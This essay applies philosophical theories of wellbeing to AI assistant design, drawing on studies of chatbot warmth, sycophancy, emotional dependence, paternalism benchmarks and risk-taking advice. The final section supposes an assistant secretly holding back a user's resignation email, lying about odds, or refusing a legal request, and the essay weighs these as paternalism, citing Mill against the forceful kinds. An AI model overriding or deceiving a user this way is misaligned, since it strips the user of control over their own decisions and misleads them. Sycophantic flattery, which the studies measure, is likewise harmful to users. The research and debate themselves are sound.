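| Avoid Value Manipulation | accept a user's unusual values without steering them towards conventional ones | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | point out a false statement without being asked | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | leave a major life decision to a user who asks the assistant to make it | 38.7% |
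| Encourage Learning | guide a student without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | decline to become, for example, the user's partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |

Each dimension has 500 requests, which GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. In Encourage Learning, a reply lost 7 points for giving the final answer and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions. When a statistics student asked for guidance without a direct explanation, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and scored 10, while Claude 3 Haiku explained everything and scored 0.

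Developers differed most on social boundaries, where all six Anthropic models were among the top eight. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 60.7%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, xAI's 21.4% and OpenAI's 21.2%. OpenAI's models ranged from 2.1% to 48.8%, so a developer's average doesn't reliably predict the score of any one of its models. Anthropic had the highest overall average but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, 23.3% compared with Meta's 56.2%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not describe current assistants.

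When asked to make a major decision for a user, assistants typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user has said they will act on the reply. But an adviser who gives a frank opinion doesn't necessarily take the decision away from the user, so some of the low-scoring replies may be ordinary good advice. In the learning requests, users explicitly ask not to see the answer, so an assistant can do well just by following instructions. The test doesn't show how the assistant would respond to a student who wants the whole essay.

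The value manipulation test is the hardest to reconcile with an objective list. Its users care about things like palindromic numbers and must choose between satisfying that preference and gaining something conventional, such as money. A model loses points for steering them towards the money. A desire theorist would find this reasonable, since the user has said what they want. An objective list theorist may think that the money would buy the user more of what is worth having, and that an assistant would help them by mentioning this. Such replies could explain part of Anthropic's low score.

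Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to grade a sample of replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, o3's agreement with people's average grade was 0.72 for important decisions but only 0.29 for encouraging learning. The learning scores are therefore a weaker guide than the decision scores to how people would grade the replies. People also disagreed with each other, and across the whole sample, one person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32.

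### Goods that leave a person cold

An assistant that protects knowledge, achievement and friendship could still offer someone a life that doesn't appeal to them. Suppose a user has no interest in history, doesn't enjoy it and feels no better for knowing any. A list that includes knowledge implies that an assistant benefits them a little each time it tells them a fact about the Habsburgs. Railton's resonance constraint rules out this benefit if history wouldn't appeal to the user even if they were fully informed.

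Reichlin replies that people usually come to value the goods on his list after some experience of them. Shy people who expect nothing from friendship often find that it improves their lives. Some goods also include the positive attitude that is supposedly missing. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined Samantha, who loves someone and is loved in return but has no positive attitude towards the relationship. Reichlin doubts that this would be love. He accepts that a few reasonable people may never warm to some item, but maintains that it is still good. An assistant can't tell in advance who these people are, so it could suggest a small way to try something new and stop if the user isn't interested.

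Hybrid theories meet the objection more directly by requiring that the person enjoy or endorse a good before it benefits them. A simple version multiplies each item in the sum by a third number:

W = Σₖ (wₖ × gₖ × eₖ)

Here eₖ runs from 0, if the person neither enjoys nor endorses the good, to 1, if they fully enjoy or endorse it. Knowledge about the Habsburgs now adds nothing to the bored user's wellbeing. An assistant could benefit people both by helping them get worthwhile things and by helping them appreciate those they already have.

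Unexpectedly, the formula implies that the eighty-five-year-old gains nothing whether the assistant lies or tells the truth, because they would enjoy the lie, which isn't knowledge or achievement, and hate hearing the truth. The hybrid theorist's case against lying must then rest on something other than the user's wellbeing. For the younger novelist, the truth may be unwelcome tonight and valuable in a month, once they have used it to improve the book. This gives the assistant a reason to deliver it in a way the novelist can learn to appreciate.

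A strict hybrid theory also gives no value to a hot bath or a silly joke unless pleasure is on the list. Most people would want to add pleasure, but then the delight that the lie produces counts as a benefit again, and the theorist has to argue that knowledge matters more.

A hybrid theory that requires people to currently enjoy or endorse a good also has trouble with health, which seems to be good for people even when they don't notice it. A hybrid theorist could instead count what people would endorse if they thought about it, but would then face the problems of working out what an informed self would think.

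### Who chooses the list

A philosopher who leaves religion off a list affects very few people, but a developer who does so shapes the advice millions of users receive, many of whom think faith is the most important thing in their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general complaint against such lists élitism, and notes that a theory could be élitist and still be true. That may be enough to defend the theory, but a developer also has to justify acting on the list.

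Reichlin's test was meant to make the choice less arbitrary by appealing to what most people want, enjoy and miss, but it still depends partly on the judgement of whoever applies it. He allows stamp collecting and excludes counting blades of grass because only stamp collecting has a recognisable place in human life. A hobby that few people understand might fail that requirement just because it is rare.

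Putting autonomy on the list gives users some protection, because imposing the other goods on them then counts as a loss, but gains in those goods can still outweigh it. If deciding for a user lowers their autonomy by 2 units and raises their health by 5, the weighted sum is higher when the assistant decides. A developer who wants users to keep control would need a separate rule that no total can override.

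Another solution is to let users set the weights themselves, while the items remain objective goods. Reichlin's theory permits this because people can give the items different priorities and still live well. One user could tell an assistant to teach them as much French as possible and handle their accounts without explanation, and another could ask for the reverse.

The developer would still choose the weights for everyone who never opened the settings. Users who could set any weight to zero could also turn the list back into a record of their preferences. They would also need some idea of what they were giving up, and people who rely on an assistant may not have one. The students with GPT Base could have given learning a high weight, but they wouldn't have known from their own experience that they were learning less.

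## Emotional support: where the theories disagree about comfort and attachment

Friendships, like skills, can fade gradually. Suppose a lonely user who lives alone talks to an assistant about their day for an hour every night. They feel better afterwards and want to continue. Before they started, they saw friends twice a week, and now they see them once a week.

The assistant's developer could choose among three policies. With unlimited warmth, the assistant is as affectionate as the user likes for as long as they like. With encouragement, it is just as warm but also asks about the user's friends, and might suggest calling one of them or help plan a dinner. With limits, it ends the conversation after twenty minutes, or becomes more reserved the longer the user stays.

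Each theory makes the case for unlimited warmth depend on a different fact.

| Theory | Deciding fact | Unlimited warmth is good for the user if |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | the user's mood over the coming months and years | the comfort lasts and outweighs any later loneliness |
| Actual desires | what the user wants now, and how strongly | they want the conversations more than the evenings with friends |
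| Informed desires | what the user would want if they saw the whole pattern | they would still choose to spend their evenings this way |
| Objective list | whether the user is losing friendship | the friendships are intact, or the assistant supplies the same good |

Encouraging the user to see friends is the easiest policy to defend, since the user keeps the conversations and may also regain the evening with friends. But if the assistant brings up friends every night, the user may feel like a nuisance. Limits on the conversations need the most evidence, because they take away something the user enjoys and wants, and the user may just spend the extra time alone.

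### Mood tonight and mood next year

To illustrate what a hedonist would need to find out, suppose an evening with friends is worth 4 points to the user. An evening with a long, warm conversation with the assistant is worth 1, an evening with a short conversation 0, and an evening alone −1.

| Situation | Evenings with friends | Other evenings | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 2 × 4 | 5 × (−1) | 3 |
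| Unlimited warmth | 1 × 4 | 6 × 1 | 10 |
| Encouragement, user sees friends more | 2 × 4 | 5 × 1 | 13 |
| Limits, user sees friends more | 2 × 4 | 5 × 0 | 8 |
| Limits, user stays at home | 1 × 4 | 6 × 0 | 4 |

On these numbers, unlimited warmth leaves the user better off than they were before, and better off than limits would, even if with limits they went back to seeing their friends twice a week. But if the comfort wears off until an evening of long conversation is worth −0.5, unlimited warmth gives a total of 1, and the user would have been better off without the assistant.

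Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how long such comfort lasts. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings researchers can modify, and trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding the vector made replies warmer, with more humour, expressions of emotion and interest in the user, while subtracting it made them cold and formal.

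In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults had at least one conversation with the model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, from very cold to very warm. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model had a record of earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

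The participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. Warm models left people 2.53 percentage points more positive than cold ones, averaged over the month. The benefit from warm models shrank by 0.12 points a session, or about 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. After four weeks, the researchers detected no difference between the warm and cold groups in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

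The mood gain is relative to deliberately cold models, so it doesn't show how much better a lonely person feels after talking to a warm assistant than after watching television. Adding the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the gain may come from flattery.

The topic of conversation seems to matter too. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had used the model only once, the policy debaters were better off and the emotional group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have displaced something more beneficial, without doing direct harm. This is uncertain, because they didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. Still, a hedonistic developer might want the assistant to talk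 with the lonely user about films and politics as well as their day.

The lonely user also talks for much longer than these participants did. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, but let them decide how long to talk.

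Participants who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. The evidence on topic is stronger because the researchers assigned the topics. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot.

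Average loneliness fell slightly over the month. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the fall could be due to the season or the holidays. Even the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day, less than half the hour a day that the lonely user spends.

### Liking the assistant and wanting it

On a theory of actual desires, the user's wish to continue the conversations supports unlimited warmth, and limits directly frustrate that wish. But the user may want to keep their friends even more. Encouragement to keep up those friendships could then satisfy both desires, if the user is willing to hear it.

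A desire theorist might also ask what kind of wanting this is. Psychologists distinguish liking something (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but in addictions people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of this pattern in their trial.

At first, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired a little of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones more. They never rated the warm models as more helpful.

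Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Their sadness rose at every setting, and faster with warm models. At the end of the month, people who had used warm models were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. When the trial ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used it once, though again the researchers hadn't assigned people to these groups at random.

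Kirk and colleagues then compared how each participant's liking and wanting changed. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%, while 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person will show this pattern. The estimate rises to one in 11 when a warm model is combined with emotional topics, which is the lonely user's situation.

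"Dependency" may be too strong a word for what the study measured. People are often sad when a holiday ends, but we don't usually say they depend on it. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. A person could also fall into the group by liking the model very slightly less and missing it very slightly more.

If the pattern is real, it helps desire theorists who, like Heathwood, distinguish what appeals to a person from what they are only disposed to seek. On this view, a user who opens the app every night out of habit, but no longer finds the conversations appealing, gets little benefit from continuing. The user in the original case still enjoys the conversations. If that enjoyment lasts, the theory supports letting the user continue, although using a warm assistant may have strengthened the desire.

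Attachment and enjoyment were both highest at the moderately warm setting, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become warmer over time. The median 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the moderately warm setting. A company could therefore move towards the setting that creates the most attachment just by following what users enjoy.

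### What the user would want on reflection

An informed-desire theorist would ask whether the user would choose these evenings if they could see the whole pattern. The user knows tonight's conversation was pleasant, but may not have noticed that they see their friends half as often as before, or realized that the comfort tends to fade. The assistant could point out both and ask whether this is how they want to spend their time.

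Some users would say that one evening a week with friends is plenty. Others would be dismayed to see their friends so little, and might ask the assistant to end their conversations at ten o'clock. A limit that the user chooses after thinking about it fits desire-satisfaction theory well, but a developer who sets the same limit for everyone is guessing what each user would choose.

Interviews suggest some chatbot users would rather talk to a person. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and moved on to personal matters without noticing. Some couldn't afford therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends. One, who relied on a chatbot to talk through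 their feelings, wished they had a person for this and wouldn't wish their position on anyone.

For most of these people, the chatbot filled gaps without replacing the support they already had. On reflection, they might want a friend or a therapist first and the chatbot second, but limits on chatbot use would take the chatbot away without giving them a friend. The study can't show how common this is, and it left out anyone who had tried chatbots and given them up.

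People who compare different kinds of assistant often choose the comforting one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but participants weren't told which was which. Just under 55% most wanted to continue with the version that agreed with them. Participants who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

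These participants knew more about the alternatives than most users, who never try them. But they had only three exchanges with each version, and an informed choice would also require knowing what happens after weeks of use.

### Whether the friendships are being lost

An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good would want to know whether the assistant is damaging the user's friendships. A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to answering this. They randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all, and reported results for 1,364 of them. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

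Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant spent about as much time with others but were less satisfied with that time, scoring 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. They felt better after each conversation, but their general mood was no better than the other groups'. They did not feel better understood by other people, and showed no change in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

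Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant changed the standard by which participants judged their friends. Participants with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction, though the analysis can't prove that it caused the fall.

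Another of their experiments suggests how a friendship might weaken. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who used the sycophantic version expected that feeling understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. A user who has spent an hour going over their day with an assistant may have less reason to call a friend about it.

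The differences in the three-week trial were small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Participants without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results can't show whether a neutral assistant is better or worse for friendships than none. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of what an objective list theorist cares about. A difficult evening with a friend who is going through a divorce may be unsatisfying and still matter a lot to the friendship. A better test would follow people for years and measure how much they still confided in their friends and helped them.

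It also matters why the lonely user sees their friends less. If one of the friends has had a baby, limiting the conversations won't bring back the second evening.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) provides some evidence for encouragement. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks students how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities, some of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to go on a waiting list.

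By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive mood than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative mood.

Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflicts of interest. The waiting list is also a weakness, because students may have felt better just from knowing they were getting help. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the real-life activities contributed to the sense of belonging, but they didn't test the chatbot without them. The students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

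None of the four trials tested limits. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as a person uses it more, while encouraging them to connect with other people. Their own results are a reason for caution, because among people who used the chatbot for longer, those with a neutral, professional voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those who typed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. A lonely person could easily take a sudden change of tone as a rejection.

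### Whether the assistant could be the friend

The user may have exchanged one kind of friendship for another. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether a friend has to have feelings.

The case against calling an assistant a friend starts from the idea that friends care about each other. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that if caring involves feeling concern for someone, an assistant without feelings can only simulate it. They assume that assistants have no feelings but don't claim to settle the matter. They also mention a debate about whether a machine could meet conditions for friendship that go back to Aristotle, such as reciprocity, equality and mutual empathy. A lonely user can't cheer the assistant up after a bad day or give up an evening for its sake, and never has to apologise to it, because it has no known feelings to hurt.

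Manzini and colleagues note that people value some relationships that aren't fully reciprocal, such as that of a parent and child. This shows that the two sides of a valuable relationship don't have to contribute equally. But even a baby can be comforted or frightened, so the example doesn't show that a relationship can be valuable when one side has no feelings.

Someone who thinks the assistant could be a friend might do better to argue that what friends do matters more than what they feel. A friend listens, remembers what you said last week and tells you when you are wrong, and an assistant can be designed to do all of this. Kagan's deceived businessman is a problem for this argument, because the people around him behave just as loving relatives and respectful colleagues would, yet many people think he lacks something important.

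The businessman's case differs from the lonely user's because he is deceived, while the user knows they are talking to an AI. To remove this difference, suppose he finds out that everyone is acting and decides to enjoy their company anyway. It would still be odd to say that he has friends.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine may also affect users less over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used warm models for a month rated them about 14 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale than participants who used cold models rated theirs. The warm-model group was also slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious.

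An assistant could provide something worthwhile without being a friend. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed said chatbots helped them put their feelings into words. An objective list that includes knowledge might count this as self-knowledge. Manzini and colleagues add that some people may want an assistant's company precisely because it isn't human. Reichlin's test for objective goods gives a mixed result. People miss a warm assistant when they lose it, but under the test the satisfaction should also last, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues it had started to fade within a month.

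If an assistant's company is a lesser good than friendship, an objective-list theorist has a reason to let a lonely user keep talking to it and a stronger reason to help them see their friends. The conversations could be a clear gain for someone who would otherwise talk to nobody.

### Conditions for an appropriate relationship

Manzini and colleagues ask what would make a relationship with an assistant inappropriate, so they don't need to decide whether an assistant can be a friend. They take four values from human relationships, treat them as minimum conditions, and leave people to decide what else they want from an assistant.

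On this view, the relationship should benefit the user, and there is a presumption against it if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. It should also leave room for human flourishing, meaning personal growth. The concern is that an assistant that always agrees gives people no practice dealing with someone who has a will of their own, and may lead them to expect the same agreement from their friends. The lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found gives this concern some support.

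The third value is autonomy. Developers shouldn't design an assistant to make people emotionally dependent, for example by having it say that it missed them, and they should test for unintended dependence. Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists as a possible model because their professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. The fourth value, care, applies mainly to the developer. If people come to rely on an assistant, its developer should try to understand their needs and reduce the harm to them if it withdraws the service.

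Unlimited warmth fails these conditions if the assistant tells the lonely user that it was worried about them all day, but it might pass without such claims. Encouragement fits the conditions well, as long as the user can ask the assistant to stop. On limits, Manzini and colleagues propose research on safeguards ranging from reminders for adults after long use to stricter controls that parents can set for children.

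They leave open whether an assistant should serve its user's short-term wants or longer-term interests, and say developers need to research this. The theories disagree about the lonely user over the same question. The conditions can therefore rule out some ways of being warm, but they don't establish how much warmth is good for someone.

Manzini and colleagues also point out that a relationship can be good for the user but inappropriate because of its effects on other people. The lonely user's friends may be lonely too, and a theory of the user's wellbeing counts their loss only if it affects the user.

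### A user who is content

Now suppose the user is sixty, has had few friends for most of their life and rarely feels lonely. They have talked to the assistant most nights for two years and are usually in good spirits. When the assistant asks whether they would like to spend more time with other people, they think about it and say no.

The trials lasted three to six weeks and mostly report average effects, so they provide little evidence about this person. A trial that followed contented people with few friends for several years would help a hedonist, who needs to know whether the good mood lasts. It would help a desire theorist less, because the user has already given a considered answer, although an informed-desire theorist might want to know whether two years with the assistant had influenced that answer.

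An objective list theorist could accept every result of such a trial and still think that the user's life would be better with friends. If the user scored well on mood and loneliness every year until they died, a hedonist would conclude that they had done well without friends, while the list theorist would conclude only that they had been happy. Loneliness scales can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how people feel about the company they have. A hybrid theorist would say that friendship could benefit this user only if they came to enjoy or endorse it, and nobody can know whether they would until they try it.

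The assistant could suggest that the user accept a neighbour's invitation to dinner, since people sometimes enjoy company more than they expect. If the user goes and has a dull evening, hedonists and desire theorists would see little reason for the assistant to suggest it again. List theorists would still see a reason, unless they give more weight to the user's autonomy.

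## Risky choices: where the theories disagree about advice

The contented user risks only one dull evening at the neighbour's dinner, but other advice carries much larger risks. For example, a user who works in an accounts department might ask an assistant whether to quit and open a bakery. The job is steady, the user's savings would last two years, and the assistant estimates that the bakery has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the user will have to look for another office job.

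### The job and the bakery

This table uses made-up values, from 0 to 100, for how well the next ten years would go for the user on each theory.

| Theory | Staying | Bakery succeeds | Bakery fails | Expected value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 50 | 55 | 40 | 46 |
| Desire theory | 30 | 90 | 25 | 51 |
| Objective list | 50 | 70 | 40 | 52 |

The expected value is each outcome's value times its probability, added together. For the hedonist, that is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 40 = 46.

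The hedonist's values are close together because even a successful baker gets up at four and worries about the rent. The desire theorist's are far apart because the user has wanted a bakery since their teens. Staying leaves that desire frustrated, so failing is only a little worse than staying. A list theorist would count a successful bakery as an achievement and a failed one as years of lost evenings with friends, though the user would have learned something. On these numbers, a hedonist would advise staying, while a desire theorist and a list theorist would advise leaving.

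The three scales can't be compared. A point of pleasure is not the same amount of anything as a point of satisfied desire, so the 52 in the last row doesn't mean that the list theorist has the strongest case for the bakery. Adding up the differences between leaving and staying, which are −4, 21 and 2, doesn't work either. The total is 19 in favour of leaving, but the hedonist could multiply all their values by ten without changing their advice, and the total would then be −17. A developer who isn't sure which theory is right needs a further argument for combining them.

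The theories also differ in how accurately the assistant has to know the odds. A hedonist would recommend the bakery only if its chance of success were above 67%. A desire theorist would recommend it at anything above 8%, so the assistant could be badly wrong about bakeries and still give the right advice. The list theorist's threshold is 33%, and overestimating the chance by seven points could reverse the recommendation. On that theory, it would be worth asking about the lease and the takings of similar shops first.

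### Attitudes to risk

Judged by expected value, a 40% chance of gaining ten points is as good as gaining four points for certain, but many people would rather have the four points. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

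Nobody can make both choices by maximising expected value, however they value the money. The first choice requires an 11% chance of $1 million to be worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the American philosopher Lara Buchak defended a rule that permits both. For a choice with two possible outcomes, it is:

V = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

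Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and reflects the person's attitude to risk. The person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible gain above it, weighted by r(p). If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives the gain less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability, so that a 40% chance of success gets a weight of 0.16. With more than two outcomes, each further gain is weighted by r applied to the chance of doing at least that well. If $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, squaring the probabilities leads to both of the popular choices in Allais's example.

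| Theory | Staying | Leaving, probability squared | Chance of success needed, probability squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 50 | 42.4 | 82% |
| Desire theory | 30 | 35.4 | 28% |
| Objective list | 50 | 44.8 | 58% |

Only the list theorist's advice changes. The hedonist already advised against the bakery, and the desire theorist still favours it because the user has so little to lose. Two list theorists can now give opposite advice even if they agree about what is good for the user and how likely the bakery is to succeed.

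Some decision theorists regard this kind of caution as a mistake, because someone who always maximises expected value will probably come out ahead over a long series of gambles. This is a good argument about small bets, but people make too few decisions as big as opening a bakery for their good and bad luck to even out.

### Whose attitude the assistant should use

The assistant can't recommend anything about the bakery without taking some attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks which attitude people should adopt when they choose for someone else. They might be free to use any reasonable attitude, including their own, they might be required to use one particular attitude, or they might have to defer to the attitude of the person they are choosing for.

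Clatterbuck and colleagues connect these answers to two views of an AI system that acts for its user. On one view, the system is the user's representative and should take the risks the user would take. On the other, it is a tool for getting good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk. Investment firms similarly offer ready-made portfolios because cautious clients who chose every investment themselves would probably earn less.

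They also describe a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, leaving the client slightly richer than safe investments would have. If the client was cautious only as a strategy for getting money, they seem to have lost nothing.

The theories of wellbeing give different answers about this client. A hedonist finds no harm, because the client felt no fear. A desire theorist may find harm, because the client wanted safe investments and didn't get them. A theorist with autonomy on their list can say that the client lost some control over their life. The last two theorists therefore have a reason to defer to the user's attitude to risk, even when a different attitude would probably bring better results.

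To defer to the user, the assistant has to find out their attitude to risk. Economists measure this by offering people a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The chance of the bigger prize rises with each choice, and the economists note when people switch to the riskier lottery. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were cautious, depending on the stakes and on whether the money was real. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that different methods give inconsistent results for the same people. Someone who is careful with lottery tickets may be bold about their career. The assistant would learn more by asking whether the user would be glad to have tried even if the bakery closed after two years.

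The user may also dislike their own caution. If they say they regret turning down every chance they ever had, an assistant that copied their usual attitude to risk would help them turn down another. An informed-desire theorist would ask which attitude the user endorses on reflection.

When nobody knows a person's attitude to risk, Buchak thinks that others should choose cautiously for them. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen objects to using this principle for people who don't exist yet. An assistant needs this default less, because it can ask its user. Always assuming caution would also steer users towards steady jobs, even when they had good reason to leave. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose the riskier option for someone, and that this is easier to justify when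 all their options are bad. The user's options might all be bad if, for example, their employer were about to close the accounts department.

A developer has a different perspective, because one decision about the assistant affects many users. Thoma's chapter *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. She thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose to save the one person. But someone who designs a system to make thousands of such decisions will almost certainly save more people if it always takes the gamble.

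The same reasoning applies to bakeries. On the list theorist's values, a user who leaves gains 20 points or loses 10. If 1,000 such users leave, about 400 will succeed, and the group gains overall if at least 334 do. That is nearly certain if their outcomes are independent, although a recession could close most of the bakeries at once. A developer who looked only at the total would have the assistant advise every user to leave, however cautious the user was.

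About 600 of those users would end up worse off, though, and they gain nothing from another baker's success. Buchak (2026) argued in a conference talk that taking a risk for one person is closely connected to dividing benefits and burdens among many. If so, a developer can't decide what to do for each user from the total alone.

Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. A designer's perspective may be right for a rescue centre, because no victim is entitled to decide where the ambulance goes. But leaving a job is the user's decision, so the assistant should advise according to the user's attitude to risk.

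### A choice that changes the user

The move may change the user's values. Someone who now cares about free weekends and a pension might, after three years of running a bakery, care much more about independence and good bread. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people facing some choices, such as whether to become a parent, can't know beforehand what the new life is like, and that living it changes what they want. If Paul is right, neither the user nor the assistant can fill in the table with much confidence. She suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

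Richard Pettigrew took a more mathematical approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which was to combine the values that a person holds at different times, giving each some weight. Suppose the user now values life in the office at 50 and life as a baker at 40, with the risk of failure already included. If they stay, their values won't change. If they leave, they will come to value the baker's life at 70. With a weight of w on the later self, leaving is worth:

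(1 − w) × 40 + w × 70 = 40 + 30w

This is more than 50 when w is above one third. The calculation assumes that the user's present and later values fit on a single scale, and someone has to choose w. With a weight of 1, the assistant could recommend any change that people come to like, including the one from writing a novel to reading its daily chapters. It would advise against almost everything people learn to love by doing it if the weight were 0.

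A hedonist doesn't have to choose between the two sets of values, because to them only the user's pleasure and suffering count. But they still have to predict how the new life will feel, so Paul's point about ignorance applies to them too.

The assistant could suggest that the user work in someone else's bakery on Saturdays for a month before resigning. They would find out how they feel about starting at four in the morning, but not about owing the bank money. The assistant could also tell them what former office workers say about the change, as long as it doesn't claim to know that this user will react the same way.

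### From what is good to what is permitted

If the assistant concludes that leaving would be bad for the user, it still has to decide how to respond. It could inform them by giving the odds and saying how uncertain they are. It could challenge them by saying that it thinks the bakery is a mistake and why. It could decline to help, for example by refusing to write the resignation letter. Or it could override them, by secretly holding the letter back if it has access to their email, or by lying about the odds if it doesn't.

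Informing and challenging the user leave the decision with them. Overriding the user for their own good is paternalistic. Declining to help is harder to classify. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help them do it. The client can go elsewhere, and the user can write their own letter. But if several large companies trained their assistants to refuse the same legal request, going elsewhere would be much harder, and the refusals would work like a regulation. An assistant that declines should at least say so, because pretending to be incapable would be deceptive.

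Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure that someone is acting voluntarily and knows what they are doing. If the user believes that nine in ten bakeries succeed, a soft paternalist could justify delaying the letter, but only until the user understands the real figures. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop someone even when they understand the risk and are acting voluntarily, if the harm is serious enough.

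Mill gave the classic argument against hard paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to force them to do something, though it is a good reason to argue or plead with them. Mill was a hedonist, so his argument didn't assume that freedom is the only good. He argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and that outsiders who interfere tend to rely on general assumptions that don't fit the case. He also thought that people develop by making choices, and that society learns which ways of living are worthwhile because different people try different ones.

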